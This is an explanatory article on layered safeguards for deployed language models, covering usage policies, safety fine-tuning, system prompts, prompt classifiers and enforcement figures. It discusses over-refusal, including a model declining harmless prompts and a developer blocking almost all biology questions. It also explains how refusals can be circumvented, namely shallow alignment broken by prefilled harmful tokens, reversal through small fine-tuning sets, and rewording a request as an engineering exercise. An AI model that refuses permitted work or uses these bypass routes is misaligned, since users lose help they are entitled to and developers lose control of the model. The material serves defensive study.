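# Layered safeguards for deployed language models: usage policies, fine-tuning, system prompts and automated prompt screening

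## What are the layers, and what happens to a prompt as it passes through them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots and to other businesses as components for their products. A model that can help with almost any written task can also help with harmful ones, so the companies restrict its use in several ways. They publish rules that customers must accept (a usage policy), train the model further to decline certain requests (one use of fine-tuning), place standing instructions before each conversation (the system prompt), and run automated checks on what users send (prompt screening). Each of these safeguards sometimes fails. Defense in depth means using several together so that when one fails, another may still prevent harm.

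### How a model becomes a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written for policymakers, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and the model learns to predict the next word. Each time a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model with broad abilities, but this model may ignore instructions and produce harmful text as readily as useful text.

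Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model in March 2023, describes two forms of it. In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores serve as rewards in training the main model. OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request, which made GPT-4 more likely to decline them. Because fine-tuning changes the model's weights, its effects are present in every product built on that model.

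A system prompt alters no weights. It is text that the model reads before the user's first message, and the user usually never sees it. Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps*, a guide to running language models in business, describes it as a set of plain-language instructions that guide the system's behavior. Often its writer is an operator, meaning a business or programmer who builds a product on another company's model. The model's developer may also keep a standing system prompt of its own, a meta system prompt, which applies to all conversations in a product and ranks above the instructions of operators and users. (Microsoft's similar word "metaprompt" covers any system prompt.)

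A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as allowed or not. Many classifiers give a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system acts.

Customers therefore use more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the other three layers operate outside it.

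### One question, from the keyboard to the account review

Suppose a user asks how the toxins in a snake's venom make a person's blood pressure collapse. The user could be a pharmacology student, a drug chemist or a poisoner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts how scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in order to develop captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. Knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts toxicology in this category. Products differ in which checks they run and in what order, but the following is a typical route for a prompt, pieced together from what the large developers have published.

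**Sign-up.** Before asking anything, the user accepts the terms. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* summarizes the company's policies, which prohibit weapons development, threats and attempts to get around safeguards, among other things. Written rules don't block anyone by themselves, but the developer can also detect fraudulent registrations, ask for proof of identity or exclude certain countries. A poisoner who accepts the terms and pays with a valid card still gets through.

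**Input check.** A classifier screens the prompt before it reaches the main model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a freely downloadable classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe and gives it a score for each category of harm. The application determines what happens next, and may let the prompt pass, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or refer it to a human reviewer. The score thresholds can differ between a consumer chatbot and a research laboratory.

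With Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, screening can also trigger a fallback to another model. When the biology classifier flags a question, the system sends it to Opus 5, a capable model with weaker biology skills, which answers instead. Which model answers the venom question depends on its wording. Since an update in August 2026, Anthropic expects far fewer fallbacks on educational and everyday health questions, so Fable 5 probably answers the student. A chemist's request for help isolating the toxin still goes to Opus 5 because it is professional toxicology.

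**System prompt.** The software now joins the question to the standing instructions. If a tutoring company has told the model to keep to the school syllabus, the model may respond to the venom question by politely changing the subject. The system can also add instructions to the system prompt in response to the input check. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that this can happen when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. Either way, the layer works only as far as the model follows the instructions.

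**The model's answer.** Fine-tuning shapes how the model responds. It may answer in full, explain the textbook mechanism but leave out anything that would help to poison someone, or refuse. Two people could also get different answers to the same question from the same model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that model with an additional, stricter refusal boundary, covering more dual-use requests, which the company can switch on for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

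**Output check.** A classifier then checks the model's answer, to catch harmful answers to prompts that looked harmless. Some classifiers run while the model is still generating, so the system can cut an answer off partway. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety runs both the prompt and the answer through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at severity levels that the customer can configure. A classifier covers only the harms its makers had in mind, so a plain pharmacology question, which fits none of those four categories, would most likely pass. Operators also use output checks for more routine purposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists format, regulatory content and whether the answer agrees with the documents it draws on.

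**Later review.** Providers can still inspect an account after the user has received an answer. OpenAI searches for signs of misuse with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited ones. It assesses flagged accounts in context and can revoke access. Its milder measures, as described in 2023, are warnings and temporary suspensions. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then analyzes the summaries to find accounts whose requests look harmful only in aggregate. For example, a month of questions that drift from how a venom works to dose to concealment is much stronger evidence of misuse than a single question about venom.

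Review after the fact can still be useful when an attacker needs more than one answer. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help with a series of problems, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one safeguard. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis about how attackers work, and it fits a long project better than a harm that needs only one good answer.

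### False positives and misses

Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or flags, as when the student's question goes to the weaker model. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful request that gets through. Moving the classifier's threshold without retraining it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Retraining it to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately can reduce both.

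Developers sometimes choose to block far too much rather than too little. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and it describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign but trigger the classifier anyway. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that letting a harmful biology request through could be catastrophic, and the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

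Fine-tuned refusals show the same tension, and their false positives are called over-refusals. An early version of GPT-4 declined innocuous requests and hedged too much. Three years later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on biology prompts without outside classifiers. On the most severe requests, the share of safe responses rose to 0.998, from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On benign requests, the share that the model did not wrongly refuse fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The trade looks good, although a drop of about one percentage point affects many people when harmless questions far outnumber dangerous ones.

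### What each safeguard acts on

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, groups safeguards by what they change. Its scheme covers the most severe risks, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, but the groups also apply to other risks, and the four layers roughly fit into them.

| Group | What it changes | Examples | Where the four layers fall |
|---|---|---|---|
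| Capability limitation | What the model knows or is able to do | Filtering the training data; unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge | Fine-tuning, when the aim is removal |
| Behavioral alignment | How the model responds to requests | Training on examples of refusal; human feedback | Fine-tuning in its usual form; the system prompt fits best here |
| Detection and intervention | What happens to suspicious use | Classifiers, human review, ended sessions | Prompt screening |
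| Access control | Who may use which model, and what the model can reach | Identity checks, tiered access, staged release | The usage policy and decisions about accounts |

The Forum has a fifth group, the supporting ecosystem, for help that developers give to outside defenders, such as sharing information about threats. A user's prompt never passes through it. The usage policy has its own row, but a change to the wording of Anthropic's policy can affect every other layer, because the policy informs what the company trains Claude to decline and what its classifiers look for.

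The most important distinction in the table is between its first two rows, behavior and capability. Behavior is what a model does when asked, while capability is what it could do if someone undid its training to decline. A model that refuses to discuss venom extraction may still have everything it learned about the subject in pre-training. OpenAI said of GPT-4 in 2023 that fine-tuning can modify behavior, but the underlying capabilities "remain latent". The Forum takes the same view of current safety training and adds that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes be enough to reverse it. Removing the capability would be more robust in principle, but the Forum still classes unlearning as exploratory and warns that removing all dual-use science would ruin a model for medicine and security work. A fallback avoids part of this problem. Fable 5 keeps its knowledge of toxicology, and a model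 with less of that knowledge handles the questions that trigger the classifier.

### Where the layered scheme came from

The GPT-4 system card already describes most of this layered approach. OpenAI combined changes to the model with what it called system-level measures: usage policies, monitoring, classifiers, and penalties for users who repeatedly broke the rules. By OpenAI's count, training made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. But the company called its safeguards brittle in some cases and advised other developers to "adopt layers of mitigations throughout the model system".

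OpenAI also gave a reason for layers that is unrelated to attackers. A refusal trained into a model affects every use of it, but the right response often depends on the setting. OpenAI's example was the sentence "I will kill you", which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. Only a layer closer to the product can take the setting into account.

Microsoft (2023) was giving programmers a layered plan by October of that year. Its LLMOps guide set out the version that became standard in the company's teaching, which has four layers: the model, a safety system of classifiers, the system prompt and the documents supplied to the model, and the user experience. *Mitigate potential harms*, a Microsoft training unit for developers, keeps the same four but replaces the guide's term "metaprompt" with "system message". Usage policies are not among the layers. Microsoft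 was advising companies on how to design an application, and the fourth layer covers interface design, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also compares layered safeguards to those in aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, where an accident requires several defenses to fail together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, drew the layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and ordered them in time from training through deployment and later monitoring to society's ability to absorb harm. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) observes that the major laboratories shared this approach by 2026. With GPT-5, OpenAI had extended it from prompts and answers to the tools that a model uses. Extra layers add less protection if they have the same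 weaknesses, so OpenAI now trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

### Who controls which layer

Microsoft calls the model and the safety system platform layers, because the same protections serve many applications, and leaves the system prompt and the interface to whoever builds the application. Control of a model that customers reach over the internet is therefore divided roughly as follows. The developer writes the usage policy, does the safety fine-tuning, runs its own classifiers and can close accounts. The operator writes a system prompt, may add classifiers with its own thresholds, and decides what its product does with a flagged request. The user controls little beyond the prompt, unless the developer offers trusted access, meaning looser safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

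Under this division, an operator that runs a service for toxicologists can write in its system prompt that its users are professionals, but this does not switch off the developer's classifier for the venom question. To have it switched off, the operator has to apply to the developer.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, change who controls the layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assigns the model layer to the provider when customers reach a model through the provider's servers, and to the deployer when the weights are open. Whoever downloads the model then chooses the system prompt, the classifiers and any further fine-tuning, which can remove the refusals that earlier fine-tuning added. The original developer may still attach a usage policy to the download, but it can't screen the traffic or suspend a user's account.

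## What does a usage policy add to technical safeguards?

A usage policy binds customers by contract and gives the developer's engineers a list of what the other safeguards should catch. Companies that use OpenAI's models accept OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which incorporate the usage policies, so a business that breaks a usage policy also breaks its contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, even through a cloud provider or another company's app, so someone chatting with a shop's assistant may be subject to rules they have never read.

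Engineers need the usage policy's list of prohibited uses because nobody can train a classifier to recognize "harm" in general. They have to sort example prompts into categories, and someone has to decide what a category such as weapons design covers. Those decisions start with the policy, although the written instructions for a classifier go into much more detail.

Companies also revise their usage policies in response to what they learn from enforcement. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, but the relevant rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company has gathered these rules into one section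 on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. The section also covers building networks of seemingly unrelated websites to influence search results and chatbot answers, a practice that Rijo (2026) highlighted for marketers in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

### The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, and has three parts. One part, the universal usage standards, lists prohibitions that apply to everyone. Its fifteen headings range from attacks on power grids to spam and fake reviews, and one new rule forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty toward the models.

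Anthropic's high-risk requirements apply when a model's output could affect a particular person's health, legal rights, finances, job, or access to housing, education or essential services. If a landlord uses software to rank rental applications, for example, someone with the training or experience to judge the ranking, and the authority to change it, must review it before anyone acts on it. The landlord must also tell the applicants that it used AI. Anthropic makes exceptions for some decisions that wholly favor the person concerned, so an insurer can pay a claim in full without a reviewer but needs one to pay only part of it.

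The 2026 version adds rules for machines that act on the model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time. The machine itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must enforce limits on things like speed and force. The policy therefore requires operators to build technical safeguards that Anthropic can't install for them.

The third part, the additional guidelines, covers a few kinds of product. A consumer chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. Whoever builds or deploys an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, is responsible for what it does.

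OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, are shorter and consist mostly of plain prohibitions. OpenAI groups them under aims such as protecting people and respecting privacy, and a separate section prohibits using its models to train competing ones. Some rules are meant mainly for operators. Operators may not automate high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, credit or medicine without human review, and they may not offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

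The two companies prohibit much the same things at the extremes, such as biological weapons and the sexual abuse of children. They differ more on ordinary uses:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Permits it on systems that the user owns or has authorization to test | Prohibits breaching "another's system or property", with no separate clause on authorization |
| Political campaigning | Prohibits deception, voter suppression and mass automated messages that hide their origin | Prohibits campaigning and lobbying |
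| Decisions with serious effects on people | Requires a qualified reviewer and disclosure, with some exceptions for favorable decisions | Requires human review |
| Sexually explicit content | Prohibits it for all users | Prohibits non-consensual content and anything that sexualizes minors, with no general ban |
| Police work | Prohibits using the model in decisions to investigate, arrest or sentence; may tailor contracts for some government customers | Requires OpenAI's approval |

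Rules on political content show how usage policies change. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) restated a ban on promoting any candidate, party or issue. Users complained that this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt elections or target voters. Rijo reports that the November 2026 version also drops the blanket ban on personalized vote targeting. Anthropic now allows an honest fundraising letter for a candidate, while OpenAI prohibits it. Flagging the letter would therefore be an error for a classifier at Anthropic but correct at OpenAI, so a classifier's error rate means little without the policy it enforces.

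### Why a prompt can't settle whether security research is allowed

Under the cybersecurity section of Anthropic's usage policy, which dates from the 2025 update, users may not discover or exploit vulnerabilities (flaws that an intruder could use) without the system owner's authorization. They may look for flaws in systems that they own, operate or have the owner's permission to test, and within the scope of an authorized bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

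Suppose a user pastes in the code of a login page and asks Claude to find its weaknesses. The user could be the programmer who wrote the page, a tester with a signed contract, a bug bounty hunter working within or outside the program's scope, or someone who stole the code. All of them could send the same prompt. A classifier can recognize vulnerability research, but whether the request breaks the rule depends on an agreement between the user and somebody else, which isn't in the prompt. The user could paste in a letter of authorization, but it might be forged, and the model usually can't check with the owner.

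Even genuine evidence of legitimate work can mislead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If so, the attacker could have proved that they had done legitimate work for their own victims. A bounty program authorizes someone to find and report a flaw, but not to steal the data behind it, which happens later and may involve other tools.

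More context helps investigators judge whether activity is legitimate. Another operator in the same report downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. An investigator who sees that record doesn't need a contract to judge whether the work was authorized. Developers can also seek evidence outside the conversation, as Anthropic does when security professionals apply to its Cyber Verification Program.

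Anthropic states in its usage policy that a blocked prompt does not by itself indicate a violation. A tester working under contract may be blocked while following every rule, and a thief may still get an answer.

### How a company enforces its policy

Enforcing a usage policy begins with detecting violations. Anthropic runs classifiers and hash-matching, and it also gets tips from intelligence partners and, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), reports from users.

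People then review some of what the tools flag, because a flag alone doesn't prove a violation. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to vetted organizations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The other flags were not necessarily errors, since a company can respond in milder ways, but banning on every flag would have caught many people whom the reviewers chose not to ban.

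Complicated cases go to investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how they work out what the account holder was doing, how they were doing it and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it.

Anthropic can penalize a violation by warning the user, throttling the account (limiting how much it can send in a given time), restricting it in other ways, suspending it or closing it. The policy doesn't commit the company to taking these steps in order. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* sets out a more definite sequence for people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT. OpenAI interrupts the attempt with a warning, explains the consequences and directs the person to help. It also removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure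 of the account or a report to the authorities.

Both companies report apparent CSAM without any such sequence. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that passes them to the police. Users who think a ban was a mistake can appeal. Anthropic uses what its investigators learn to improve its classifiers and policies, and shares some of it with governments and other companies.

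### What the published figures can't show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement data (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so software must be making most of the decisions. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

The sixteenfold rise in bans in a year probably overstates the growth in misuse. Claude gained users, and detection may have improved. The two totals may also count different things, because the 2025 page mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 page also lists breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries may use Claude. One person can also account for many bans. Anthropic prohibits automated account creation and opening a new account after a ban, presumably because people do both.

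The total also has no breakdown by rule, so a reader can't tell how many people were banned for seeking help with a nerve agent and how many for signing up from an unsupported country. For a separate study of attackers' methods, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned under its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. If that is close to all of them, such bans are a tiny fraction of the total, but the company presents the number as the size of a dataset, not a complete count.

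Appeals give some information about wrongful bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. In the second half of 2024, it received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans, or about one for every 24 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). The company could have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them. Neither ratio is an error rate for all bans. Appeals in early 2026 equaled only about 3.5% of bans, and the people who don't appeal include both spammers and innocent users who switch to another chatbot.

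Reports to the authorities are just as hard to compare. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for previously unknown material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the same period, but no total for bans. OpenAI's count is more than eight times as large, but this doesn't show which service has the worse problem, because the companies have different products and different numbers of users. The counts also don't measure the number of offenders. OpenAI explained of its 2025 figures that it may file several reports about the same user or image.

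OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders could not tell whether referrals had risen or fallen. OpenAI plans to report regularly from early 2027, which will help show trends. But all of these figures count actions that companies took, and judging how well enforcement works also requires knowing how many violations went unnoticed.

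### Do policies stop only the honest?

Critics often object that usage policies restrain only people who were not going to do much harm anyway, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, and in October 2026 it banned a group of Russian operators who had got around this with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker stole an API key, a code that lets software use a company's account, and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks. The attacker did not have to accept the terms of use because someone else already had.

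EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's filing to go public that customers who violated its rules supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Accepting the usage policy evidently did not stop them. The company also warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth, which gives it a financial reason to enforce its rules less strictly.

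Written rules help a company justify a ban, but it does not always need a specific one. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it could close many accounts without citing a specific prohibition. Specific rules do make bans more predictable, and they give whoever hears an appeal a standard for judging it. That matters a good deal to the 42,000 customers whose bans Anthropic reversed, but it does little to stop a determined attacker.

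Usage policies cover harms that no filter could find in a prompt. Russian operators banned by OpenAI ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the center published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators did make some fake leaked documents, but an internal progress report looks like ordinary office work, so a classifier would have little reason to block it.

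The rule made the operation a violation, but investigators had to uncover it. By the time they did, the operators were claiming that news outlets had picked up their false stories. A policy can extend enforcement to harms like this one, but only if the company also pays for investigations, and even then the ban may come late.

The strongest argument for a usage policy is that it can require operators to add checks that prompt screening can't verify. Most of the harms on Anthropic's high-risk list come from people who are not hiding anything, such as a landlord who ranks tenants or an employer who screens applicants. A prompt asking a model to rank forty job applications doesn't show whether a qualified person will check the result. A firm that is willing to add this check may not think of it until a contract requires it. Customers and lawyers may then push the firm to comply without any action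 from the developer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns German product teams that a client or their own legal department can now hold them to whatever the policy states explicitly.

The weak point of a usage policy is checking that operators follow it. OpenAI once reviewed its customers' applications in advance and could be strict. In February 2021, for example, it clarified that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and the next month it dropped registration and turned to monitoring for violations. OpenAI's 2026 policy requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that resell direct access to its models. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's requires an ordinary operator to prove that the human reviewer exists, and the companies' enforcement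 figures do not show how often they penalize operators for omitting one.

A policy can still restrain a powerful customer that takes it seriously. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A customer that planned to ignore the restrictions would have had little reason to dispute them. Anthropic's current policy lets the company tailor the rules in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

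## How does added fine-tuning data change what a model is willing to do?

Fine-tuning changes how the model itself responds to prohibited requests, whereas a usage policy puts obligations on customers. In the simplest form, refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers still use this method, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists more reliable refusal of harmful cyber requests among the safeguards the company added to GPT-6 Astra before release. But the added examples can also teach a model to give a limited answer, consult a written rule or explain its decision, and these choices affect how it handles requests that nobody anticipated.

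### Building the data

Fine-tuning starts with a behavior that the developer wants to change. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) wanted openly available models to stop following malicious instructions. They found no public dataset for this, so they made one. They took 2,000 questions from a collection, published by Anthropic, of people's attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed the results. They mixed these examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers so that the model would also learn to be useful. They then trained the model on the combined data and tested it on new prompts.

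Developers now usually add contrast examples, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For example, "How can I kill weeds?" resembles a question about killing a person, so developers pair it with a helpful answer to teach the model where the boundary lies. That boundary comes from the developer's written rules. *SpecAlign* (2026) presents an automated way to generate examples near the boundary directly from those rules, using several models that work against each other, so the developer can produce new data when it changes a rule.

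Testing then shows what the data missed, and the process starts again. Some failures appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. The company gave some staff access to a model built for very long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures its existing tests had missed. It used those failures to create new tests and train the model further before restoring limited access.

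### How the share of added data shifts the model

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. For a prompt x and a desired answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

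Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second token after reading the prompt and the first token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the same formula, averaged over a training set that combines ordinary examples with harmful prompts and safe refusals. A token adds 0.01 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 99%, and 4.6 if the probability is 1%. Refusals to which the model gives a very low probability therefore change the weights a lot during training, which is probably one reason that a small number of them can have a large effect.

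A made-up example shows why the share of refusals matters. Suppose the ordinary data contains ten questions of the form "How do I kill …?", about weeds, lice and frozen computer programs, all with helpful answers. The developer adds questions about killing people, all with refusals. Suppose also that the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, so it refuses all of them with the same probability. The loss is lowest when that probability equals the share of refusals in the data:

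| Refusals added to the ten helpful answers | Chance that the model refuses, whether the question is about people or weeds | Average loss that remains on the choice between refusing and answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 990 | 99% | 0.06 |

The model can remove the remaining loss only by learning to distinguish people from weeds. After 990 refusals, learning this would reduce the loss only slightly, so the model may keep refusing to discuss weeds. If the developer instead adds 90 refusals and 80 more harmless questions, the two kinds of example are equally common and the remaining loss is 0.69, so training pushes the model much harder to learn the difference. A real model has already learned a good deal about people and weeds before fine-tuning, so it will usually do better than this one.

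In the extreme case, researchers fine-tuned a model only toward refusals, and it gave the same refusal, character for character, to all 200 ordinary instructions in the test (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026).

### A few hundred examples, and then too many

To measure how the share of safety examples affects a model, Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 of them to the 20,000 ordinary examples and trained separate versions of three small models. With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harm scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mix. On three standard tests of general ability, the version with 2,000 safety examples scored within 0.4 percentage points of the version with none.

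But the version with 2,000 safety examples also gave needlessly cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data had too few harmless lookalikes, which is what the weeds example would predict. Fifty prompts is a small test, and these models are now very old, but newer ones can fail in the same way. According to *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an earlier study found that a model that reads both images and text refused 21% of benign prompts before safety fine-tuning. Afterwards it refused 95% or 64%, depending on which of two methods the researchers used. (How developers measure over-refusal, and what it costs users, is a subject of its own.)

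### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

A model can do well on refusal tests even if training has changed it very little. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mainly affected how answers began. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Over the course of harmful answers, its token probabilities differed most from the base model's in the first few tokens.

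They also made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers by making a refusal the likely opening, while changing almost nothing about how the model continues from there.

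Safety training is fragile if it only makes the first token of a harmful answer unlikely. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9, the model will produce the answer less than once in a thousand attempts. But if anything gets the model past the first token, it will complete the harmful answer nine times out of ten.

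The usual training methods don't correct this. People who write example answers rarely start to help with a crime and then refuse mid-sentence. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the bad openings that a low score could discourage.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples artificially. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, the refusal came directly after the prompt. In the other half, it came after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, so the text broke off and turned into a refusal, often without making much sense. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers, to keep its other behavior in place, and weighted the two parts as follows:

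total loss = 0.2 × (loss on refusals) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary answers)

The researchers then tested both models on answers that already began with harmful tokens. After five such tokens, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases and the retrained model in 2.8%. After 40 tokens, the figures were 57.0% and 4.5%. Retraining reduced the model's win rate against a reference model on a test of general usefulness only from 51.8% to 49.5%. One type of automated jailbreak still succeeded against the retrained model 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5% for the original.

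*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents training examples in stages. The method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on preferred and rejected answers. For models that reason before answering, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) used examples in which the reasoning starts in a harmful direction and then turns back. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signals inside models that separate harmful from harmless text and become clearer as a harmful answer continues, so a model may continue an answer that it internally represents as harmful.

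### Teaching the rule along with the answer

With refusal training, the model has to learn the rule from examples. Given a thousand refusals and a thousand helpful answers, it may learn to separate them by something superficial, such as the word "kill". OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that trains the model on the text of the rules.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related prompt, it puts the relevant rules into the system prompt and has the model reason about them and answer. A second model, which can also see the rules, filters out poor results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what is left, namely the user's request, the reasoning that cites the rules, and the answer. The model learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards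 answers that comply. Nobody has to write example answers by hand. (Whether to keep a rule in the prompt or train it into the weights is a separate decision for the developer.)

OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained in this way, was better than GPT-4o at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. Adding refusals usually improves one and worsens the other. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, though, because o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not. The method depends on that reasoning, since a model that has to answer at once has little opportunity to work through a rule.

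### Safe-completions

When OpenAI first used deliberative alignment, the model still either complied or refused, depending heavily on how the user phrased the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two versions of a question about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance, both asking for the same information. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one, so someone with bad intentions could have used the first version to get the information.

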